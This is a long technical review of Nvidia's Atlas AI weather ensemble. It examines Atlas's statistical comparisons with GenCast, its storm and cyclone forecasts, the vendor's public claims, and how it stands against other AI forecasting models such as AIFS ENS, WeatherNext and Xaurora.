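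Google DeepMind's test against ECMWF's ensemble was much larger, with GenCast forecasts throughout 2019. Forecasts that start a few hours apart cover much the same weather, so Price and colleagues couldn't treat them as independent. They resampled the year 10,000 times in blocks of consecutive forecasts, which keeps runs of similar weather together, and checked whether GenCast's lead persisted. Nvidia could apply the same method to a full year of Atlas forecasts. The dates in Nvidia's own test are at least six days apart, which makes the simpler statistical test reasonable.

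#### Hundreds of tests at once

GenCast and Atlas share 30 lead times over 15 days, so testing five variables on two scores at each lead time makes 300 tests for each version of Atlas. If Atlas and GenCast were equally good, about 15 of those tests would come out significant by chance. Kossaifi and colleagues don't describe any correction for this. The strictest common correction would require a t-statistic of about 4.4 instead of 2.05.

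The false positives would also tend to appear together. A forecast that is unusually good at day eight is probably still good at day nine, and placing a storm correctly improves the scores for wind, temperature and pressure. Price and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their 1,320 comparisons, which overlap too much to count as separate tests.

Atlas-SI's advantage over GenCast is unlikely to be due to chance, because it lasts for a week of lead times on both scores. Chance is a more likely explanation for Atlas-CRPS's gains, which cluster around days eight to ten, because a lucky set of test dates would produce gains over a few neighbouring lead times. The gains may be real, but they need to be confirmed on a second test year before anyone relies on them.

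#### One year and one winner

The t-test estimates what would happen on other dates like the 28 that Nvidia chose. All of them come from 2020, so the test can't show whether Atlas would keep its lead in a year with different large-scale patterns, such as a strong El Niño. Kossaifi and colleagues recommend testing other years.

Nvidia also tested three versions of Atlas and focused mostly on the best performer, Atlas-SI. Luck usually accounts for a little of the top score among three. Anyone with enough computing time could remove this bias by running Atlas-SI and GenCast, which are both public, on a new year of data. That year should be later than 2020, because Atlas was trained on data from 1980 to 2019.

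### How the public claims compare with the results

NVIDIA said at launch that Medium Range outperforms leading open models on "the most common forecasting variables measured by the industry", and its article on Hugging Face named GenCast as one of those models. The claim is fair for Atlas-SI over the first week. It holds for Atlas-CRPS only around days eight to ten, and it doesn't hold for Atlas-EDM at any lead time. The announcement doesn't specify which version or lead times the claim covers, although it advertises forecasts of up to 15 days.

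The Atlas paper also doesn't support the plural "models", because GenCast is the only open AI model it compares with Atlas. In Nvidia's separate test with HealDA's analyses, the company's own open model FourCastNet 3 predicted 2 m temperature better than Atlas did.

In their abstract, Kossaifi and colleagues report "statistically significant improvements on most of the variables". Against GenCast, this again holds for Atlas-SI to about day seven, if "the variables" means only the few they evaluated.

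Kossaifi and colleagues conclude that Atlas outperforms both IFS ENS and GenCast when combined with any of the three methods. Their results contradict this for GenCast, since Atlas-EDM at best matched it and Atlas-CRPS was behind for the first two days. This matters to users because many will choose Atlas-CRPS for its speed.

The broadest claim comes from the press briefing, where Mike Pritchard of Nvidia said, according to The Next Platform, that the model outperforms GenCast across its more than 70 variables. Atlas and GenCast share 71 variables. Atlas also predicts surface pressure, total water vapour and the two components of wind at 100 m, while GenCast also predicts vertical air motion at 13 levels. Showing that Atlas wins on all 71 would require results for far more than the six variables that Kossaifi and colleagues discuss, and even on those six, no version of Atlas led for the full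 15 days. The article paraphrases Pritchard, so the reporter may have merged separate statements about the number of variables and about GenCast.

Something similar probably happened in heise online's *Nvidia releases three open-source AI models for weather forecasting*, which reports that, according to Nvidia, Atlas surpasses GenCast in the number of variables. That is wrong, because GenCast predicts 84 and Atlas 75.

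## Storms, cyclones and small-scale detail

Atlas's global scores are a poor measure of how well it forecasts severe storms. Storms cover a small part of the globe, and a forecast that blurs them can get a better average score than a sharper one. Nvidia therefore examined one Atlantic storm and 46 tropical cyclones, using only Atlas-SI, the most accurate version. The results are encouraging but limited. Independent researchers have since tested several other AI models on extreme weather, but none of the studies discussed here included Atlas.

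### How a blurred forecast can win

Suppose ten weather stations stand in a row. A storm brings winds of 30 metres per second to one of them, while the other nine have 10.

| Forecast | Errors | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full-strength storm, one station too far east | 20 at two stations | 80 |
| No storm | 20 at one station | 40 |
| Winds of 20 at both the right station and its neighbour | 10 at two stations | 20 |

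The blurred forecast scores best, although it never shows the storm at full strength. The realistic forecast scores worst because it misses the storm where it occurred and predicts it where it didn't, an effect meteorologists call the double penalty.

An ensemble can avoid the problem by putting a full-strength storm in a different place in each member. But neither of Nvidia's main scores measures whether a single member looks like real weather, because the CRPS evaluates each point separately and the ensemble-mean error uses only the average of all members.

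An energy spectrum is a more direct check for blurring. It breaks a global wind map into waves and shows how much kinetic energy the waves of each length have. The total wavenumber is roughly the number of waves that fit around the Earth, so waves are about 4,000 km long at wavenumber 10 and about 200 km at wavenumber 200. A blurred forecast has too little energy at high wavenumbers, and a speckled one has too much. Like the spectral term in Atlas-CRPS's training, the spectrum doesn't depend on where the waves are, so a forecast can have a perfect spectrum and still be wrong.

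### Storm Dennis

Storm Dennis was one of the most intense storms ever recorded outside the tropics. It deepened explosively on 13 February 2020, reached its lowest pressure the next day, and brought destructive winds and heavy rain to the British Isles on the 15th and 16th. Kossaifi and colleagues started an Atlas-SI ensemble at midnight UTC on 11 February and compared two members with ERA5 at lead times of two to five days.

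Both members captured the storm's rapid deepening and, up to day four, the full strength of its winds at 850 hPa. On day five, 16 February, when the storm was over land, the forecast winds were slightly too weak over Wales and westward across the Atlantic.

Kossaifi and colleagues label these members one and two, which suggests that they took the first two rather than the best two. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* reports that earlier case studies often found that AI models underestimated the peak winds of such storms, so Atlas did well here. However, Kossaifi and colleagues show no GenCast or IFS ENS forecast of Dennis, and two members can't show what probability the whole ensemble gave to a storm of this strength. Their conclusion credits Atlas with "sharp emulation of extreme events", but Dennis is their only example from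 outside the tropics.

The spectra of both members matched ERA5's closely but had somewhat too little energy above wavenumber 200. This shortfall didn't grow between day two and day five, so there was no sign of Atlas blurring the weather more with each step.

The shortage begins at about wavenumber 180, close to the limit of Atlas's one-degree grid. Smoothing by the deterministic decoder, which supplies all the finer detail, probably causes it, although Kossaifi and colleagues don't offer an explanation.

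These spectra are for winds over the whole globe, so they show little about Dennis. They also come from a single start date and stop after 20 of the 60 steps in a full forecast. A slow loss of detail could still appear in the second week.

### Forty-six tropical cyclones

For tropical cyclones, Nvidia used IBTrACS, an international archive of observed storm tracks and wind speeds. Of its 118 storms for 2020, Kossaifi and colleagues kept the 46 that lasted at least seven days, so that every lead time up to a week had the same number of storms. For each storm, they ran 32 ensemble members with Atlas-SI and 32 with GenCast, all starting at the time of the storm's first report in IBTrACS.

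TempestExtremes, a standard tracking program, looks for cyclone centres on each forecast map and links them into a track. The researchers measured the distance between the cyclone's average position across the ensemble members and its observed position, as well as the error in wind speed.

Atlas-SI and GenCast had similar track errors up to about 80 hours, after which Atlas-SI's were smaller. Their wind-speed errors matched until 144 hours, after which Atlas-SI's were slightly larger. Kossaifi and colleagues report no significance test for either result, although they ran such tests on the global scores. Errors vary widely from storm to storm, so with 46 storms the differences at longer lead times could be due to chance. Overall, the results suggest that Atlas-SI tracks cyclones about as well as GenCast.

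#### Problems with the comparison

Nvidia chose only storms that lasted at least a week, which a forecaster couldn't know on a storm's first day. This excludes 72 storms and means that a model isn't penalized for predicting that dying storms will last too long. The test also can't count false alarms, where a model predicts a cyclone that never forms. Nvidia tested both models on the same storms, so these limitations affect the comparison between them less than they affect each model's measured errors.

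The tracker settings are a more direct concern. Nvidia used the tracker's standard settings for Atlas's six-hourly maps, but used settings from GenCast's developers for GenCast's 12-hourly maps. A storm can move twice as far in 12 hours as in six, so the program is more likely to lose it or link it to the wrong storm. Some of the difference between the models may therefore come from the tracking. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared other models at 12-hour intervals, using every second map from those with six-hour steps. Nvidia could do the same with Atlas.

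#### Eta, Damien and Krovanh

Kossaifi and colleagues also show the predicted tracks of three storms, including Hurricane Eta, a Category 4 storm that killed at least 175 people in late 2020. After striking Nicaragua, Eta turned east and later made landfall in Cuba and the United States. Atlas-SI predicted that the eastward turn was more likely, while GenCast favoured a westward track.

Cyclone Damien, a Category 2 storm, hit Western Australia in February 2020. GenCast's forecast tracks came ashore too far east. Atlas-SI's had less of this bias, and several followed the real track closely. For Krovanh, a weak storm that formed in December, Atlas-SI's tracks covered the storm's whole path, while GenCast's ended before they reached the southern shores of Vietnam and Cambodia.

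These cases show what a good forecast looks like, but they are weak evidence of which model is better. If the two were equally good, each would do better on about half of the 46 storms, so it would be easy to find three that favour Atlas. Kossaifi and colleagues don't explain how they chose these three. Damien may not belong to the test set, since it lasted only about six days by the dates they give.

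A single storm also isn't enough to judge whether a probability was right. If one model gave Eta a 60% chance of turning east and another gave it 40%, the first looks better afterwards, but the second could still be more reliable over many storms. The problem with Krovanh may come from the tracking program, which can easily lose a weak storm between maps 12 hours apart.

Eta shows a weakness in the track score. When some members take the storm east and others take it west, their average position lies in between, where no member may have put the storm. Chalumeau and colleagues instead turned the members' positions into a probability map and checked how much of the probability fell near the storm's true position.

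### Why the winds come out too weak

ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of tropical cyclones, so a model that reproduces ERA5 perfectly will too. According to *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025), ERA5 differs from IBTrACS partly because it gives instantaneous wind averaged over a grid cell, while IBTrACS gives estimates of sustained wind at a single point.

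Nvidia appears to have scored wind speed against IBTrACS. The tie between Atlas-SI and GenCast doesn't show that either predicts a cyclone's strength well, because both could have similar errors by predicting winds that are far too weak. For example, if the observed wind is 55 metres per second and the models predict 30 and 32, their errors are 25 and 23.

Fine-tuning Atlas on ECMWF's operational analyses might not solve this. Chalumeau and colleagues tested FGN and a version of GenCast that Google DeepMind had fine-tuned in this way. Both still tended to underestimate peak winds relative to the operational analysis, and their storms' winds and pressures remained closer to ERA5's.

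The storms were still internally consistent, in that stronger winds came with lower central pressures. The rank correlation between the two was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the operational analysis. This suggests that the models underestimate storms' strength but capture their basic structure.

Correcting the forecast afterwards may work better. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) applies a simple correction to the output of ECMWF's single-forecast AI model. The corrected forecasts of peak wind and lowest pressure were competitive with the best operational ones from 12 hours to seven days ahead, even for storms that strengthened rapidly. Google DeepMind has instead trained a dedicated model partly on cyclone data. Atlas's users could try a correction like the one in *AIFS-TC*, since it requires no change to the model.

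### How other AI ensembles handle cyclones

Chalumeau and colleagues found that GenCast is good at tracking cyclones, which makes Atlas-SI's rough tie with it more meaningful. They tested AI ensembles on storms that reached hurricane strength. The last column below converts their average scores into a ratio. A value of 2 means that the model typically gave twice as much probability as IFS ENS to the area around the storm's true position.

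| Storms scored | Model | Share of storms on which it beat IFS ENS | Probability near the true position, relative to IFS ENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 from 2021–2023 | GenCast | 68% | 1.2 |
| 106 from 2021–2023 | FourCastNet 3 | 58% | 1.1 |
| 41 from 2025 | FGN | About 90% | 2.5 |
| 41 from 2025 | GenCast, fine-tuned | 78% | 1.7 |

The 2021–2023 results are the better guide to Atlas because the models tested, like Atlas, learned only from ERA5 and started their forecasts from it. These results suggest that Atlas-SI would track cyclones somewhat better than IFS ENS. However, Chalumeau and colleagues note that in another benchmark, TCBench, the American physics-based ensemble beat the AI ensembles on tracks.

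Their results also show that a global score is a poor guide to how well a model forecasts cyclones. GenCast's CRPS was only about 1% better than FourCastNet 3's worldwide, but its lead was three to five percentage points larger around cyclones for most of the first nine days. FourCastNet 3's predicted peak winds were still less biased for about the first six days, so a better score around a storm doesn't guarantee better forecasts of its strongest winds.

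### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

The evidence on forecasting record-breaking weather has shifted since Zhang and colleagues found that ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast beat single-forecast AI models. Their main comparison scored only the places where a record was broken. This favours a model that predicts too many records, because its false alarms don't count, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. To address this, they also tested cases where the forecast exceeded the record, and the ranking was the same.

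*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by that study's lead author, re-examined the question by counting both missed records and false alarms in 2022. The physics forecast missed 47% of heat records, and 65% of the heat records it predicted never happened. Aurora, Microsoft's AI model, missed 73%, but only 29% of its predicted records were false alarms. The physics forecast generally ranked first on a score that ignored false alarms. On a score that penalised false alarms more than misses, it ranked behind all the AI models at longer lead times. Which forecast is better depends on whether a missed heatwave or a needless warning does more harm.

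*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) removes such differences by recalibrating every model's forecasts before comparing them. After recalibration, GraphCast beat the physics forecast for every variable, type of record and lead time in the study.

The evidence favours AI more clearly for ensembles. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* reports that 39–45% of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than any member of IFS ENS predicted, compared with 11–21% for a fine-tuned GenCast and 9–17% for FGN.

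*Beyond the record* evaluates four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind. Their scores for heat records were 18–34% better than those of IFS ENS at two days ahead, but only 2–10% better at ten days. Results for wind were mixed, and a small version of GenCast scored 29% worse than IFS ENS at two days.

Those scores compare forecasts with ERA5. When the researchers used ECMWF's operational analysis instead, the three models trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than IFS ENS at the threshold for a heat record, but usually did better at temperatures well beyond that threshold. Atlas was also trained only on ERA5, so its ranking would probably depend on the reference data too.

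Atlas's narrow ensembles are also a concern. IFS ENS missed many heat records partly because its members' near-surface temperatures were too similar. Atlas-CRPS is the most overconfident version of Atlas, so users who choose it for its speed may get forecasts that miss more records than a better-spread ensemble would.

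## Where Atlas stands among other AI forecasting models

GenCast was no longer the strongest AI ensemble when Nvidia tested Atlas against it. Kossaifi and colleagues acknowledge that they left out ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, and Google DeepMind's FGN because both were trained on ECMWF's operational analyses as well as ERA5, while Atlas and GenCast were trained on ERA5 alone. They write that a comparison with the two omitted models "might prove revealing".

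This is a good reason for a test of design, but it matters less to someone who is choosing a model and wants the best forecast.

The test year was also an obstacle, because Nvidia used 2020, and ECMWF's and Google's models had probably trained on that year's weather. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, both versions of AIFS ENS trained on ERA5 for 1979 to 2022. Google's *WeatherNext evaluations* lists operational data from 2016 onwards among the training data for its models.

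Nvidia could have avoided this by testing on 2025. AIFS ENS had been running live since July of that year, and release notes copied by Ecosyste.ms show that Nvidia added it to Earth2Studio one release before Atlas, so Nvidia's own software could run both models. FGN would have been harder to include because Google DeepMind hadn't yet published its weights, although Google made its forecasts available. Atlas would have been at some disadvantage without fine-tuning, but the result would have shown users what to expect from it in live use.

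Fine-tuning might not take long either. ECMWF fine-tuned AIFS ENS for 7,900 steps after 300,000 steps on ERA5, or less than 3% as many.

The argument about training data also doesn't explain why Nvidia left out FourCastNet 3, its own open ensemble model, which learned only from ERA5.

### The main alternatives

The table leaves out accuracy because the developers tested their models in such different ways.

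| Model | Released | How it generates an ensemble | Grid spacing | Members | Training data besides ERA5 | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | January 2026 | Interpolant, diffusion or CRPS training | 28 km | User's choice | None | Yes, except the diffusion version |
| AIFS ENS v2 | May 2026 | CRPS training at several scales | 31 km | 51 | Operational analyses | Yes |
| WeatherNext 2 (FGN) | June 2025 | CRPS training | 28 km | 64 | Operational analyses, cyclone records | Since August 2026 |
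| WeatherNext Cyclones | 2025 | CRPS training | 28 km | Up to 1,000 | Operational analyses, cyclone records | Since August 2026 |
| WeatherNext 3 | August 2026 | CRPS training | 5–28 km, depending on the variable | 64 | Operational analyses, satellite images, weather stations, rainfall estimates, cyclone records | Apparently not |
| FourCastNet 3 | July 2025 | CRPS training with a spectral term | 28 km | User's choice | None | Yes |
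| Xaurora | October 2026 | Interpolant with CRPS training | 28 km | User's choice | Builds on Microsoft's pretrained Aurora | Code promised |

#### AIFS ENS

ECMWF introduced the current version of AIFS ENS on 12 May 2026. It runs four times a day, and anyone can download the forecasts for free. It also predicts several things that Atlas doesn't, including ocean waves, snow cover, soil moisture, cloud and sunshine.

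In AIFS ENS, 50 of the 51 members start from the varied analyses that ECMWF makes for its physics-based ensemble, according to *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Google's newest model. AIFS ENS therefore accounts for uncertainty in the starting state, which Nvidia's test of Atlas left out.

When the first version went live, ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models, including in surface temperature. In the new version, ECMWF adopted its multi-scale loss and stopped smoothing the previous state before each step. Atlas doesn't use this kind of smoothing either, so ECMWF's decision is mildly reassuring about Atlas's design.

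#### WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones

Google puts WeatherNext 2's improvement over GenCast at around 10–20% across variables, lead times and levels, and says it runs eight times faster.

When Nvidia launched Atlas in January 2026, it claimed that the model outperformed leading open models. On 6 August 2026, Google DeepMind released the weights of WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones, which gave Atlas a much stronger open competitor than it had at launch.

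WeatherNext Cyclones is nearly the same model. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes training it on global weather data together with records of nearly 5,000 storms, so it could learn from observed wind speeds, which ERA5 underestimates. For storms in 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of both track and strength were on average as good as other leading models' two-day forecasts. Atlas-SI only roughly matched GenCast on cyclones, so it is probably well behind WeatherNext Cyclones.

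The same announcement offers some support for Atlas's coarse grid. A small version, WeatherNext 2-mini, works at 111 km, the same grid spacing as Atlas's forecasting network, and Google DeepMind says it also performs very well. The company's researchers don't fully understand how a model can predict a cyclone's strength from such coarse data. Training on storm records may be essential, in which case Atlas would need it too.

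#### WeatherNext 3

Google released WeatherNext 3 on 31 August 2026 (Google, *Release notes*, 2026) and now recommends it instead of WeatherNext 2 for new projects. Its main advance is taking in satellite images directly.

An analysis is several hours old when it becomes available. At 2 p.m. UTC, the newest one is for 6 a.m., but WeatherNext 3 can also use hourly satellite images up to 1 p.m. It combines the images with a short ECMWF forecast from the 6 a.m. analysis and can start a new forecast every hour. Rasp and colleagues found that starting forecasts hourly gained two to three hours of lead time for rain. WeatherNext 3 still depends on a physics-based centre, as Atlas does unless it starts from HealDA.

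Google's specification lists limits on two of the model's headline features. Forecasts that start at midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m. UTC run for 15 days, while the others stop after 48 hours. The 5 km resolution applies only to temperature and dew point near the ground. Other surface variables have a 10 km grid, and variables higher in the atmosphere are on the same quarter-degree grid as Atlas.

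In tests on 2024 data, WeatherNext 3's CRPS was about 5% better than WeatherNext 2's for upper-air variables, equivalent to around six hours of lead time. The gains were larger near the ground. At weather stations excluded from training, its temperature score was up to 30% better than WeatherNext 2's at short lead times, and up to 40% better than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

Rasp and colleagues also ran a near-real-time comparison from 1 July to 11 August 2026, using the models' operational data feeds. WeatherNext 3 beat AIFS ENS v2 by about 10% on upper-air variables in the first week of each forecast. They acknowledge that six weeks in one season is a small sample, but the comparison is closer to everyday use than a test on past years.

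WeatherNext 3 supports Nvidia's argument for scale but weakens its argument for a plain transformer. Google DeepMind made the network wider and deeper, so it evidently also expects scale to help. But it kept the specialised mesh, and much of the improvement near the ground came from a finer grid and real observations, which a larger plain transformer trained only on ERA5 would lack.

The paper also supports overfitting as the cause of Atlas-CRPS's narrow ensembles. Rasp and colleagues describe the same mechanism in their own model and counter it by switching off random parts of the network. They switch off the same parts for all members of an ensemble during training, but different parts for each member in a real forecast, which adds spread. Nvidia could try the same remedy.

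#### FourCastNet 3

Comparing Atlas with FourCastNet 3 is the natural way to test whether Atlas loses anything by ignoring the shape of the Earth. FourCastNet 3 uses operations defined on a sphere, so it treats a weather pattern in much the same way wherever it occurs, while Atlas has to learn to do this from examples.

The only published comparison of Atlas-SI and FourCastNet 3 is Nvidia's test with HealDA's analyses, in which Atlas-SI did better on Z500 and FourCastNet 3 did better on 2 m temperature. Atlas doesn't seem to have lost much accuracy by dropping the spherical design, but it hasn't clearly gained any either. FourCastNet 3 is far faster than Atlas-SI because it needs only one pass through its network for each six-hour step.

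#### Xaurora

Xaurora is the model most similar to Atlas-SI, since both use stochastic interpolants. Walt and colleagues built it from the small version of Aurora, which has about a tenth as many parameters as the full model. Adapting it took 42 hours on 16 A100 processors. Xaurora makes a 15-day forecast in seven minutes on one A100, compared with about 94 minutes for Atlas-SI, mainly because it has a smaller network and takes fewer sampling steps.

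In a test on 2022, Xaurora came close to ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and an operational version of GenCast but generally didn't beat them. Atlas-SI is probably more accurate than Xaurora. Xaurora's ensemble mean had a typical five-day error in Z500 of 306 m²/s². Atlas's was 308 when it started from HealDA's analyses, which reduced other models' skill by the equivalent of half a day to a day of lead time. The two tests used different grids, so the comparison is only rough.

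When Walt and colleagues replaced the interpolant with diffusion and kept ten sampling steps, the five-day error in Z500 nearly doubled. They suggest that ten steps may be too few for a method that starts from pure noise. If the same is true of Atlas, Atlas-SI could be a better candidate than Atlas-EDM for faster sampling.

They also found a way to widen an ensemble after the forecast has finished. They take each member's difference from the ensemble mean, split it into waves, and multiply each wave by a factor that depends on its length and the lead time. Factors chosen using forecasts for 2021 corrected most of the lack of spread in forecasts for 2022 and improved the CRPS by up to 15%. Atlas's users could apply this method without retraining the model, although the method can't add a storm that no member predicted.

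### Comparing models through GenCast

Several developers have compared their models with GenCast, which might allow an indirect ranking. If Atlas's error is a times GenCast's and another model's is f times GenCast's, then Atlas's error is a/f times the other model's. For example, if Atlas-SI's error were 3% lower than GenCast's and WeatherNext 2's were 15% lower, Atlas-SI's error would be 0.97/0.85, or about 1.14, times WeatherNext 2's.

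This calculation works only if both tests measured the same thing. Nvidia ran the version of GenCast trained on ERA5 alone, started it from ERA5, and scored it on 28 dates in 2020. Google DeepMind also has a version fine-tuned on operational analyses, and Google's summary of the 10–20% improvement doesn't specify the version, year or reference data. WeatherNext 2 also had more training data than Atlas, so the calculation couldn't show which design is better.

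The indirect evidence still favours WeatherNext 2, particularly in the second week. Nvidia found no difference between Atlas-SI and GenCast after about day seven, and a 10% advantage would probably have shown up even with 28 dates. If WeatherNext 2 is 10–20% better than GenCast at those lead times, it is also better than Atlas-SI. The gap may be smaller than that, because good models become more alike towards day 15.

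Comparing Atlas-SI with ASTRA, the quarter-degree model from Seoul, through their leads over GenCast can be misleading. Choi and Hong tested ASTRA on 2020, the same year Nvidia used, and scored it against ERA5 on the same grid. For Z500, ASTRA's CRPS was better than GenCast's out to nine days, but the lead was statistically significant only for the first three and a half. Atlas-SI's lead over GenCast was significant for about seven days, which makes it seem better than ASTRA.

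But how many days one model stays significantly better than another depends on the statistical test as well as the models. Choi and Hong used 732 start times. On the quarter-degree grid, they compared ASTRA with GenCast's published scores using a more cautious test than Nvidia's. On a 1.5-degree grid, they could compare most variables date by date. In that comparison, from day three onwards, ASTRA was significantly better than GenCast in 168 of 500 combinations of variable and lead time, and significantly worse in four. These results can't show whether ASTRA or Atlas-SI is more accurate.

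ASTRA is much cheaper to run, however. It produces a 15-day member in 46 seconds on a consumer graphics card, an RTX 5090.

An independent study found that GenCast's global CRPS was about 1% better than FourCastNet 3's, and Atlas-SI beat GenCast in the first week of the forecast, which suggests that Atlas-SI should also beat FourCastNet 3. In the HealDA test, which compared Atlas-SI and FourCastNet 3 directly, Atlas-SI did better on Z500 but not on 2 m temperature, so an indirect ranking may not hold for every variable.

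### Independent tests and later versions

No independent test of Atlas appears to have been published as of early December 2026. The Xaurora and WeatherNext 3 papers both cite Atlas but leave it out of their main comparisons. The HealDA test included Atlas, but most of the researchers who ran that test work at Nvidia.

Brightband is well placed to run such a test because it makes daily forecasts with Medium Range and maintains Operational WeatherBench, a live comparison of AI and physics-based models. Google cites that benchmark as independent evidence that WeatherNext 3 is the most accurate global model to date. It isn't clear whether Brightband also scores Atlas there. An Atlas score would be valuable despite Brightband's ties to Nvidia, because live forecasts can't benefit from ERA5's future observations.

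On 29 July 2026, Google deprecated its ready-made forecasts from GenCast, the main AI model Nvidia tested Atlas against, and moved users to newer models. Researchers can still run GenCast themselves, but future tests will probably use WeatherNext 2 or AIFS ENS as the standard.

Nvidia doesn't appear to have released a successor to Atlas or a version fine-tuned on operational analyses. The main known change since January is that Nvidia added Atlas-CRPS to the download. In September, the company still described Atlas as a model that predicts ERA5 variables.
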